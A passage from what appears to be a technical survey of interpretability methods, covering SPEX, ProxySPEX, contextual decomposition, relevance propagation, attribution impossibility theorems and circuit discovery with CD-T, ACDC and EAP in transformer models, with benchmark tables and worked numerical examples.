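Random masks hide about half of the input. For a 1,000-word review, nearly all of them keep between 450 and 550 words, so R² mostly measures how well a method predicts the model's response to half-blank text. Readers usually care more about small changes to the original text. In a test more relevant to such changes, Kang and colleagues removed the few features that each method ranked as most influential. On long inputs, removing the features SPEX ranked highest changed the output more than removing those ranked highest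 by the methods without interactions.

SPEX used an average of 82 coefficients for the longest reviews. This fits the sparsity assumption but doesn't establish it, because with an R² of 0.71, SPEX may have missed many small interactions. Better evidence comes from research that calculates interactions from all 2ⁿ masks, which is possible when the input has few parts. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to match the outputs closely for every mask.

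In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) report 50 to 150 interactions per prompt in a set of models that includes Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They define interactions differently, as effects that appear when all of certain words are present ("and") or when at least one is ("or"). They also choose the split between the two types so that few interactions are large, which makes sparsity easier to find. Interactions shared by two models tended to involve fewer words than those found in only one model, which largely cancelled each other out.

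### A trolley problem and a photograph

SPEX needs only a model's outputs, so Kang and colleagues could apply it to GPT-4o mini, a closed model that OpenAI released in 2024. They gave it a version of the trolley problem with no dilemma, in which the runaway trolley is heading away from the five people on the track and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. When asked whether it is true that "you should not pull the lever", the model wrongly answered "false" 92% of the time.

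SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words, these two plus "pulling" and "lever". These words are typical of the original dilemma, so Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to it.

*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that replaced words with synonyms instead of masking them. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words reduced the error rate to almost zero. This is good evidence that SPEX picked out words that mattered. It doesn't prove that they acted together, because replacing only "pulling" and "lever" might have had the same effect. Testing that would help to settle the question.

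Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also did poorly on this puzzle, answering correctly 11.8% of the time, but SPEX highlighted different words. Several words in the sentence about muscle strain counted against the right answer, although the sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%.

For images, Kang and colleagues used LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. It described one photograph as "A dog playing with a basketball." They divided the photograph into 48 rectangles and blurred different combinations of them. The rectangles showing the dog and the ball had a positive interaction. Different parts of the dog had negative interactions with each other, because one part makes another partly redundant. Kang and colleagues interpret the positive interaction as a sign that the model understood that the dog was playing with the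 ball. A simpler explanation is that the model outputs "playing with" whenever it detects a dog and a ball.

### ProxySPEX and nested interactions

Tens of thousands of queries are expensive for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number by first training a cheap substitute for the model:

1. Mask random parts of the input and record the model's outputs.
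2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict those outputs from the masks. These are a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest, usually about 200.
4. Adjust these coefficients to fit the recorded outputs better, if that improves predictions on held-out masks.

Step 3 is exact and needs no further queries. For example, suppose a tree checks for "good" and then for "not". Without "good", the outputs are 0 and −0.5, so their average is −0.25 and half their difference is 0.25. With "good", the outputs are 2 and −1.5, so their average is 0.25 and half their difference is 1.75. Applying the same two operations to the averages gives 0 for the empty set and −0.25 for "good". Applying them to the half-differences gives 1 for "not" and −0.75 for the pair, as in the table above.

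Trees need fewer queries because large interactions are usually nested, meaning that their subsets also have large coefficients. Butler and colleagues measured this by listing the sets with the largest coefficients and checking, for each one, what share of its subsets with one feature fewer were also on the list. If the list contains the empty set, "not", "good" and "very good", the first three score 100%. "Very good" scores 50%, because "good" is on the list and "very" isn't, so the average is 87.5%. The actual average was above 80% for film reviews and for captioned photographs. A stricter measure, which requires every subset to be on the list, gave lower figures as the list grew longer. The analysis used DistilBERT and CLIP, a network that matches images to captions, so it is only indirect evidence about large language models that generate text.

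Part of the nesting also follows from the arithmetic. Suppose neither "not" nor "good" has any effect alone, but together they lower the logit by 3. All four Fourier coefficients then have size 0.75. "Not" has a large coefficient, even though it does nothing alone, because removing it changes the output whenever "good" is present. Nesting therefore means that the smaller sets matter on average over the masks. This is enough for a tree to find them, because a tree is usually built by splitting on a word that matters on average, then searching for further effects within each branch.

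If an interaction has no such subsets, the first split brings no improvement and the tree may never find the interaction. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness on artificial functions made up of ten random five-feature interactions without their subsets.

Nested interactions are also called "hierarchical", but the word means something different for ACD. ACD's tree divides one input into phrases, and two phrases can overlap only if one contains the other. Nested interactions can overlap without one containing the other, so "not good" and "very good" could both have large coefficients. The words in an interaction can also be anywhere in the prompt.

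### Faithfulness at a lower cost

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with LASSO, a linear model that sets small coefficients to zero. They used 20 film reviews and 50 examples each from HotpotQA, DROP and a set of captioned photographs. The reviews and DROP paragraphs had 256 to 512 words. They used DistilBERT for the reviews and CLIP for the photographs. For the question-answering tasks, the main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but the appendix lists the 3-billion-parameter model from the SPEX paper.

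ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. Overall, it was about three times as fast for DistilBERT and five times as fast for CLIP. It was also 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO on average, and the gap widened as the number of queries increased, because LASSO can't represent interactions however much data it has. With these smaller numbers of queries, SPEX often did no better than LASSO.

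The method works for anything one can switch off, including parts of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Butler and colleagues switched off random subsets of the 96 attention heads in three neighboring layers and recorded how many of 120 American history questions the model still answered correctly. They did this 5,000 times for each group of layers, which took about two and a half hours on one processor. They used the results to choose which heads to keep.

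On 111 new questions, the models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with LASSO or with the best of 5,000 random choices. This held for early, middle and late layers and for every number of heads retained. Pruning sometimes made the model more accurate than the original. The consistency is encouraging, but each question is worth almost a percentage point, so small differences in accuracy mean little. Interactions accounted for more of the effect in later layers, mostly between heads in the same layer. The experiment shows which heads matter together but not what information passes between them, which research on circuits tries to find out.

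### A rival and a critical assessment from 2026

ProxySPEX calculates the interactions of its trees, which may differ from those of the model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which corrects for this. It also trains boosted trees, but then uses the same queries to estimate the interactions in whatever the trees failed to predict, and adds these to the trees' own interactions. It also extracts interactions from deep trees faster.

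Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets of tables, text, images and graphs. Where exact interaction scores were available for comparison, ProxySHAP had a lower error than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the models for tabular data were boosted trees, which favors a method based on trees, but ProxySHAP also outperformed ProxySPEX on transformers and other networks.

The correction helps mainly when there are fewer than 30 features. With more features, the estimate of the remaining interactions becomes so noisy that it can make the result worse, unless the number of queries is very large. For a long prompt, Thies and colleagues would therefore usually leave the correction out, so the scores would again describe only the trees.

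Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, are fairly critical of SPEX, although Yu helped to develop it. They grade methods on five levels of evidence, and rate SPEX "partial" on three and "unaddressed" on two. They object that even researchers find combinations of words difficult to interpret. They also argue that SPEX's results on HotpotQA can't confirm the interactions themselves. SPEX's interactions matched the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary better than those of other methods did, but the annotators hadn't said how the sentences depend on one another.

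### What outputs alone cannot show

Two models that give the same output for every mask get the same Fourier coefficients, even if one combines "not" and "good" in its first layer and the other in its last. The coefficients also don't show effects that cancel out before the output. CD scores can reflect such differences, and CD uses the original, unaltered input. However, CD needs someone to choose the words first, whereas SPEX and ProxySPEX search for them. Kang and colleagues suggest combining their approach with information about the model's internal structure.

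The measured interaction also depends on what replaces the hidden words. SPEX and ProxySPEX mostly use a token that stands for an unknown word. Suppose we instead replaced "good" with "fine", and the model gave "fine" a logit of 0.5 and "not fine" a logit of −1. The interaction would then be −1.5 + 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −2 instead of −3. Both numbers are correct, and they differ because −3 compares "good" with a blank while −2 compares it with a milder word.

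Replacing a word with a blank is a fair comparison only if the model treats the blank as missing information. BERT learned to do this because it was trained to fill in masked words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that models that write text one word at a time, such as GPT and Llama, never learned a token that means "missing". Masked prompts are therefore unfamiliar inputs for these models, which causes the same problem as in occlusion. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls this problem missingness bias. A high R² can't rule it out, because the test inputs contain the same masks.

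Deleting the words isn't neutral either, because it changes the positions of all the words after them. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) instead leaves the text in place but prevents the model's attention heads from drawing on the hidden words. This requires access to the model's internals, so it doesn't work for closed models like GPT-4o mini. For those, repeating the analysis with different replacements, or testing the result with synonyms as in the trolley example, can show whether an interaction depends on the choice of mask.

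## Comparison with gradients and relevance propagation

Most of the tests described so far compare attributions with human labels or with the effect of removing words, and neither standard is fully reliable. A task with a known right answer avoids this problem. Arras and colleagues devised such a task for LSTMs in 2019, in the same paper that criticized the 2018 correlation tests of CD.

### Adding and subtracting two numbers

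The LSTM reads a sequence of numbers and has to add or subtract two of them. Each number comes in a vector with two entries, the other of which is zero. The two numbers to be added or subtracted are in the first entry of their vectors, and all the others are in the second. For 0.9 − 0.6, a correct explanation assigns +0.9 to the 0.9, −0.6 to the 0.6 and zero to the rest.

For each task, Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs with one hidden unit each. The training sequences had 4 to 10 numbers and the test sequences had 13 or 14. The mean squared error stayed below 0.0001, so the networks had learned the arithmetic.

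On addition, four methods did almost perfectly: gradient times input, occlusion, CD and a version of LRP called LRP-all. Their scores had correlations above 0.999 with both numbers, and less than 1% of the attribution went to other positions. Only two of the four passed on subtraction:

| Method | Correlation with first number (ideal: 1) | Correlation with second number (ideal: −1) | Share of attribution on the two numbers |
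|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99% |
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98% |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25% |
| CD | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49% |
| LRP with equal split | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42% |

CD's results also varied widely between networks. Its scores for the two numbers didn't add up to the output. Their average squared error was 0.05, higher than the error of about 0.04 from giving both numbers a score of zero.

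Subtraction, unlike addition, depends on order, so the LSTM has to use its gates to keep track of which number came first. Arras and colleagues suggest that CD fails because the gates saturate, meaning that they are so close to 0 or 1 that changing their inputs hardly affects them. Suppose two terms of 4 each enter a sigmoid gate. The gate's value is 0.9997, and halving either term would lower it by only 0.002, but CD's averaging rule credits each term with 0.25.

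CD's rule for products may add to the problem, because it leaves out products that involve both numbers when it scores either number alone. The LSTM subtracts the second number because another number came before it, so part of the effect probably comes from these products.

Occlusion gives the network an input unlike any in training, where every sequence contained two numbers to subtract. It also inserts a vector of two zeros, which never occurred in training.

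Gradient times input has an advantage here because subtraction is linear in the two numbers. Its slopes are 1 and −1, so multiplying them by the inputs gives the right scores.

LRP's success depends on how it divides a product between the gate and the signal, and only the LRP-all rule passed either task. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of −0.8, the result is −0.4. LRP-all gives all of this to the signal, while the equal split gives −0.2 to each. A third rule divides it in proportion to the two values, which gives +0.67 to the gate and −1.07 to the signal.

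Arras and colleagues describe the subtraction task as a minimum requirement. A method that fails it is hard to trust when order matters, and even one that passes may still fail on harder tasks. This seems a fair warning about CD, although an LSTM with one hidden unit is very different from one that processes reviews.

### Removing words from film reviews

In the same paper, Arras and colleagues tested the methods on an LSTM that sorted SST reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They removed up to three words from each of 1,849 reviews. For reviews the network had classified correctly, they started with the words that most supported the right class and measured how far accuracy fell. For misclassified reviews, they started with the words that most opposed the right class and measured how far accuracy rose.

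In the table, a score of 0 means a method does no better than removing random words, and 100 means it does as well as probability-based occlusion. Occlusion sets the upper end of the scale because it measures almost the same thing as the test does.

| Method | Removing supporting words | Removing opposing words |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion based on logits | 96 | 50 |
| CD | 92 | 36 |
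| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |

CD did much better here than on subtraction, while gradient times input did worse. A simple task can therefore expose a flaw in a method without predicting how the method ranks on real text.

LRP-all also handled negation sensibly. Across 213 phrases like "not good" that the network classified as negative, the negation scored an average of +2.5 toward the negative class and the positive word averaged −1.4. So single-word scores can show that "good" still counts as positive after "not", even though LRP gave "good" a score of 0 in the earlier toy network.

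### What each explanation costs

Gradient times input and LRP score every word in one forward and one backward pass. CD needs one decomposed forward pass for each word, so a 40-word review takes 40 passes. Scoring every pixel of a 224-by-224 photograph takes 50,176 passes. Software can run many of these passes in parallel, but the total computation remains much higher.

CD compares better when scoring groups of words. It can score any phrase with one more pass, and 820 passes score every contiguous phrase in a 40-word review. The same number would score all 40 words and all 780 pairs of words, which is enough to calculate every pairwise interaction. Gradient methods and LRP need no further passes for a phrase, but only because they add up the scores of its words.

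### Interactions in languages with known rules

*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) tested interaction scores on artificial languages. Small LSTMs and transformers were trained until they distinguished well-formed strings from corrupted ones with 100% accuracy. Such a network must have learned the language's rule, so the interactions it needs are known.

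One language consisted of correctly nested round and square brackets, so each opening bracket should interact most with the one that closes it. Jumelet and Zuidema ranked the interactions and averaged the ranks of the matching pairs. A score of 1 means that the matching bracket always came first, and 0.5 is what random scores would give. These are the results for an LSTM with 20 hidden units:

| Method | Replace with zeros | Replace with the other type of bracket | Replace with brackets that fit the rest |
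|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.59 | 0.84 | not tested |
| Archipelago | 0.47 | 0.53 | not tested |

The choice of replacement mattered more than the choice between the two Shapley indices. The network's output helps explain why switching bracket types works so well. Suppose the output is 1 for a well-formed string and 0 otherwise. Switching one bracket of a matching pair breaks the string, but switching both makes it well-formed again, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. For two brackets from different pairs, switching both still leaves a broken string, so the interaction is 1.

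The effect of the choice of replacements can be hard to predict. In a simpler language, where the first two symbols had to be identical, Archipelago scored a perfect 1.00 with replacements from corrupted strings and 0.24 with replacements from well-formed ones. Integrated Hessians scored 0.31 with replacements from corrupted strings and 1.00 with replacements from well-formed ones.

The finding about zeros did not hold for ordinary English. Jumelet and Zuidema trained RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then checked how strongly each word interacted with the word it depends on grammatically. The Shapley interaction index scored 0.75 with zeros and 0.70 with words sampled from real text. A simpler method, which replaces two words and records the total change, scored 0.76 with padding symbols and 0.49 with sampled words. This test is less conclusive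 than the one with brackets, because RoBERTa may not rely on these grammatical links.

Jumelet and Zuidema excluded CD, arguing that its extensions allow only neighboring features to interact. That restriction comes from ACD's search, and CD itself can score any set of words. CD also does not require replacing features, so it would avoid the problem that determined this experiment's results, but it is unknown whether it would find the matching brackets.

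### Relevance propagation in transformers

LRP needs new rules for attention because attention multiplies vectors and applies a softmax. The simplest approach treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance through the values. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that also passes relevance through the weights to the queries and keys. It divides the relevance of each product equally between the two factors and uses gradient times input for the softmax.

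Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, compared the two approaches on 29,000 examples of natural text. The task was to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They explained the difference between the logits of the two forms and counted an attribution as correct if the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

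| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| LRP, constant attention | 69% | 74% | 82% | 69% | 75% |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 87% | 89% | 69% | 61% |
| Size of gradient | 78% | 59% | 58% | 28% | 28% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 26% | 32% | 37% | 38% |
| Random scores | 8% | 28% | 28% | 24% | 24% |

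ALTI-Logit splits the logit into contributions from each layer and traces those from attention back to the input tokens. It did best on GPT-2, while AttnLRP did best on Llama. The researchers could not explain the difference. Gradient times input, which had been almost perfect on subtraction, was no better than chance on GPT-2 small. AttnLRP, which splits products equally between their factors, succeeded, although a similar rule had failed badly in the one-unit LSTMs. The best rule evidently depends on the architecture.

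The benchmark assumes that a faithful explanation points to the subject. The LSTM that Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes studied in 2019 is a counterexample, because its biases alone were usually enough to produce a singular verb. If a transformer also defaults to singular verbs, an attribution that gives a singular subject little weight could be correct. This might explain some of the errors, but it is unlikely to explain why a method does no better than chance.

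Gradients also did poorly on language models in a newer benchmark. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, gave five models passages that contradicted what they had learned in training, such as one placing a Welsh football club's headquarters in Ankara. If the model then answered "Ankara", it must have used the passage. Integrated gradients were of little use for showing this. The best of the four methods was based on the attention heads that matter most for using a passage. All four became less accurate as the passages got longer, and with two passages, each tended to favor one position over the other. Neither benchmark included CD.

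### DecompX and DePass

Two other methods resemble CD more closely because they also split activations during the forward pass. CD separates one chosen group of input tokens from everything else, whereas these methods carry a separate part for every token at once. This avoids repeating the pass but takes more memory. With 1,000 tokens, each of the 1,000 positions has 1,000 parts, so the method must store a million vectors per layer.

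*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) presents a decomposition method for BERT-style classifiers. The method holds the attention weights fixed and replaces each nonlinear function with a straight line through the origin and the point given by the function's actual input and output. It multiplies every part of the input by the line's slope, so the parts still add up to the actual output. It divides each bias among the parts according to how closely the bias aligns with each one.

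Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, cover language models that generate text. They also hold attention fixed, but share out each neuron's output using a softmax over the parts' contributions to its input. The table adds these rules to the earlier comparison of CD's two ReLU rules:

| Contributions | Output | CD, averaging rule | CD, later rule | DecompX | DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
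| 2 and −3 | 0 | 1, −1 | 2, −2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| −2 and 5 | 3 | −1, 4 | 0, 3 | −2, 5 | 0.003, 2.997 |

Each pair sums to the output. In the first row, DecompX and DePass record nothing when a unit is off, so they can't show that one word switched it off and another would have switched it on. In the second row, DePass gives a tiny positive share to a contribution that pushed the unit down.

Holding attention fixed also leaves out part of a word's influence. If "not" changes the output by reducing the model's attention to "good", neither method attributes that change to "not". Hong and colleagues consider removing these "second-order effects" an advantage because it makes the split exact, but someone studying interactions may be mainly interested in those effects. In DecompX, a phrase's score is the sum of its words' scores, apart from the treatment of biases.

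Modarressi and colleagues masked the words that each method ranked highest and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability over different amounts of masking. On SST with BERT, the drop was 0.63 for DecompX, 0.34 for integrated gradients and 0.31 for gradient times input. DecompX also led on three other datasets. But for the gradient methods, they ranked words only by the size of each word's score vector. This ranks a word that strongly opposes the prediction as high as one that strongly supports it, and masking an opposing word raises the probability. They also ran integrated gradients with about ten steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 its inventors recommend. These choices may explain part of the gap.

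Hong and colleagues tested whether DePass could find misleading text in a prompt. They trained a linear classifier to detect untruthful content in a model's activations, used DePass to trace its verdict back to the tokens, and masked the tokens most responsible. The comparison method, TACS, masks tokens whose own activations look untruthful. These are some of the models' accuracies:

| Model and dataset | No extra text | With misleading text | After TACS masking | After DePass masking |
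|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, CounterFact | 60.6% | 3.3% | 16.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, CounterFact | 72.2% | 9.5% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 83.6% | 70.3% | 71.5% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2 7B, TruthfulQA | 77.2% | 47.3% | 68.4% | 64.9% |

DePass performed best in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and TACS performed best in the other two, which were TruthfulQA with both Qwen2 models. The large gains on CounterFact suggest that tracing information back to its source helps, because by the middle layers a token's activations also contain information from other tokens.

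### What the impossibility theorems prove

Even a method that divides the output correctly may not answer the question a user has in mind. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider what happens to the output when a feature changes. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help. Their main theorem rests on four premises:

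1. **Completeness.** The scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline.
2. **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.
3. **Room to vary.** The feature can take a range of values around its actual one, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighborhood of interest.
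4. **A rich class of models.** The model could be any of a large set, including ones that behave in a given way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Suppose a user must decide between two kinds of behavior, such as rising and falling, from the scores alone. Under the theorem, the user's worst-case chances of being right for the two kinds add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves.

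An example with one feature shows why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Model A is F(x) = x. Model B rises from 0 to 1.2 as x goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1, so it also outputs 1 at x = 1. Completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases, yet raising x from 1 increases A's output and decreases B's. With more features, the proof adds up functions like these, and linearity determines each score separately. These sums contain no interactions between features, so interactions do not cause the failure.

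The theorem covers integrated gradients and Shapley values, but not the plain gradient, which isn't complete. The gradient does answer the question for a small enough change, since it measures the slope at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to guessing in almost all cases, which makes it harder to dismiss the theorem as a worst case that never occurs. Gradients did better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

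CD does not meet the first two premises. The scores of separate features need not add up to the output, as the subtraction task showed, and CD has no baseline. Linearity fails because CD's scores depend on how the network computes its output. For a network that computes x₁ + x₂ directly, with inputs 2 and −3, CD gives scores of 2 and −3. A second network computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 10) − 10, which has the same output whenever the sum is above −10. Under the rules that ACD uses, its scores are −0.67 and −0.33, so the first input has a negative score even though it raises the output.

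The theorem therefore doesn't apply to CD, but that isn't evidence that CD can predict what happens when a feature changes. In the second network, CD gets even the direction of the effect wrong.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend their theorem to sets of features, using the single-feature scores of each set's members. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature scores cannot capture even some simple functions with one group of correlated features, but it gives a positive result for methods that score groups directly. This supports scoring groups in general, but not CD's method of scoring them.

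### Choosing a method

For single features, relevance propagation is usually the best starting point because it takes little compute and has done well on tasks with a known answer. AttnLRP suits Llama models, and ALTI-Logit suits GPT-2. For other models, a small test such as verb agreement is worth running first. To find out what a change to the input would do, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and running the model again. They calculate that, for fairly smooth models, about 20,000 runs are enough to catch over 90% of those that are sensitive to a group of ten features, with no false alarms.

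CD is useful for scoring an already chosen group of words when the words are likely to modify each other, as in "not good". If they don't, their LRP scores can be added up instead, which takes less computation. For LSTMs, the subtraction results are a reason to check CD against another method when word order matters.

For interactions, Shapley-based scores have the best evidence from tasks with known rules, provided the replacement is suitable, so it makes sense to try several replacements. SPEX and ProxySPEX are the option for longer prompts. Checking a chosen pair with CD takes little compute, but its interaction scores were not tested on the arithmetic tasks or the artificial languages.

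## Following contributions inside transformers to find circuits

The methods described so far trace an output back to words or pixels. CD can also start in the middle of a network, because its rules apply to any activation that can be written as a sum of two parts. Hsu and colleagues' method, contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T), uses this property to measure how much each attention head contributes to a task and to collect the heads that matter into a circuit.

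Research on circuits has relied on a few simple tasks. In the most popular one, indirect object identification (IOI), a model reads "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. In 2023, Kevin Wang and four colleagues worked out by hand how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, does this. Their circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice and pass this on to the S-Inhibition heads, which steer the Name Mover heads away from "John". The Name Mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output. A few Negative Name Mover heads instead lower the logit of "Mary".

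### Splitting what an attention head adds

In the original method, the relevant part begins as the vectors of the chosen words. In CD-T it begins as the difference between a head's activation on the current prompt, a(x), and its average activation μ over a set of comparison prompts:

β = a(x) − μ

γ = μ

For IOI, the comparison prompts have random names in all three places, so the average captures what the head does on any sentence of this form. The deviation from that average comes from these particular names and from one of them being repeated.

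CD-T carries both parts forward to a later head or to the output. Queries, keys and values are linear functions of a layer's input, so the existing rule for linear layers splits each of them. The new rules are for attention itself. For a query q and the key kᵢ and value vᵢ at position i, the relevant parts are

β(scoreᵢ) = β(q) · β(kᵢ) / √d

β(weightᵢ) = exp(β(scoreᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(β(scoreⱼ))

β(output) = Σᵢ β(weightᵢ) × β(vᵢ)

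At each step, γ is whatever remains of the actual value.

Suppose a later head compares its query with two positions and gets scores of 4 and 0. The softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.982. Suppose also the source head added 1 to the value at the first position but did not affect the query. The relevant scores are then both 0, so the softmax gives each position a weight of 0.5. The relevant part of the output is 0.5, although the model multiplied the added 1 by 0.982. The other 0.482 goes to γ.

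If the source head had instead added 1 at the second position, which the later head almost ignores, the relevant part would again be 0.5. The true contribution would be 0.018, so γ would be −0.482. With 100 positions instead of two, the relevant weight would be 0.01 for every position. The split between β and γ can therefore differ a lot from what one would expect from the attention weights.

The first rule also counts only the product of a relevant query and a relevant key, and assigns the product of a relevant query and an irrelevant key to γ. According to Wang and colleagues, the S-Inhibition heads act mainly by changing the queries of the Name Mover heads, so CD-T's rules treat much of that effect as irrelevant. Even so, Hsu and colleagues found three of the four S-Inhibition heads when they traced relevance back from the Name Movers. Presumably, enough of the S-Inhibition heads' influence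 also reaches the Name Movers by another route, such as the values at the last position.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) decomposes attention scores before the softmax, while they can still be written as a sum. The method compares pairs of queries and keys that match on some feature with pairs that do not. The difference shows which directions in the query and key vectors carry the feature. When the researchers swapped two keys' coordinates along these directions in a toy attention head, all of the attention moved from one token to the other. The method can also show how much of a score the known features leave unexplained, but researchers have to choose the features first.

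### Searching backward from the output

CD-T builds a circuit in rounds, starting at the output and working toward the input:

1. Set the model's output as the target.
2. For each attention head before the target, split its activation into the deviation and the mean, carry both parts forward to the target, and score the head's relevance.
3. Add the heads with the highest scores to the circuit.
4. Remove any head whose absence improves the circuit's performance on the task, and repeat until no removal helps.
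5. Stop if the circuit performs about as well as the full model or has stopped improving. Otherwise, make the newly found heads the targets and return to step 2.

When the target is the output, the relevance score is usually the task's own measure applied to β. For IOI, this is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". When the targets are other heads, the score is

R(s, T) = Σ ‖β_t‖ / ‖γ_t‖

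where s is the source head, the sum runs over the targets t in T, and ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If β is (2, −1) and γ is (4, 2) at some target, the score is 3/6 = 0.5. A head that contributed (−2, 1) would score 0.5 too. The score therefore shows how strongly one head affects another but not in which direction. Hsu and colleagues see an advantage in this, since it helps them find heads that work against the right answer, such as the Negative Name Movers.

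In the first round on IOI, CD-T found the three Name Mover heads, both Negative Name Movers and several backups, which take over if the main ones fail. Later rounds found most of the heads that detect the repeated name, along with a few that are not in the manually identified circuit. Hsu and colleagues used the published analysis to decide which positions in the sentence to search. The demonstration therefore shows that CD-T's scores agree with earlier findings, but not that the algorithm would have produced them without that analysis.

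A round on GPT-2 small takes at most 144 decompositions per prompt, one for each attention head. Treating a head at each position as a separate unit multiplies that maximum by the number of tokens in the prompt. A user can then find, for example, that a head matters only at the second "John".

Scores from different layers have different typical sizes, so Hsu and colleagues divide each score by its layer's average. They also found that the calculation could become unstable after many layers if β and γ had opposite signs, so when this happens they set one of the two to zero and give the other the sum. For example, a β of 3 and a γ of −2 would become either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. The new values no longer show that the two parts opposed each other, which is a drawback for a method meant to separate supporting from opposing contributions.

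### ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG

Most other methods rely on activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value on another prompt and measures how the output changes. This gives the actual effect of one replacement but is slow. Many researchers patch edges, the connections between pairs of components, and each edge requires its own forward pass. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and larger models have about a million.

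Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, automates this process by patching edges one at a time and removing those that barely affect the output.

**Edge attribution patching (EAP)** estimates the effect of patching from the slope of the output:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is the activation on the original prompt, a′ the activation on the other prompt, and m the task's measure. Scoring all edges takes only a few passes through the model. EAP uses the same idea as gradient times input and fails in the same cases. In the earlier example, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), patching x from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but EAP estimates no effect.

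**EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG)** averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. In the example, the slope is 1 below x = 1 and 0 above it. Five points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 give an average of 0.4 and an estimated effect of −0.8, much closer to the true −1. One version moves the input vectors from one prompt to the other, which takes about as many passes as there are steps. Another moves the activations layer by layer, which multiplies the number of passes by the number of layers.

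| Method | What it calculates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | actual change from one replacement | one forward pass per edge |
| ACDC | actual changes, removing edges along the way | similar to activation patching |
| EAP | slope times difference in activation | a few passes in total |
| EAP-IG | average slope times difference in activation | EAP times the number of steps |
| CD-T | size of β compared with γ | about one forward pass per head, per round |

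Patching one component at a time can miss components that can substitute for each other. Suppose the output is the larger of two heads' contributions, and both contribute 1. Removing either head alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. As with interactions between words, a list of individual effects can't show this interaction between heads. ProxySPEX is better suited to such cases because it removes many heads at once.

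### Results on three tasks

Besides IOI, Hsu and colleagues tested CD-T on the greater-than and docstring completion tasks. In greater-than, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer numbers above 32. In docstring completion, a four-layer transformer without the usual feed-forward layers predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. It gets only 60% to 65% of these right, so the researchers used just the prompts it completed correctly.

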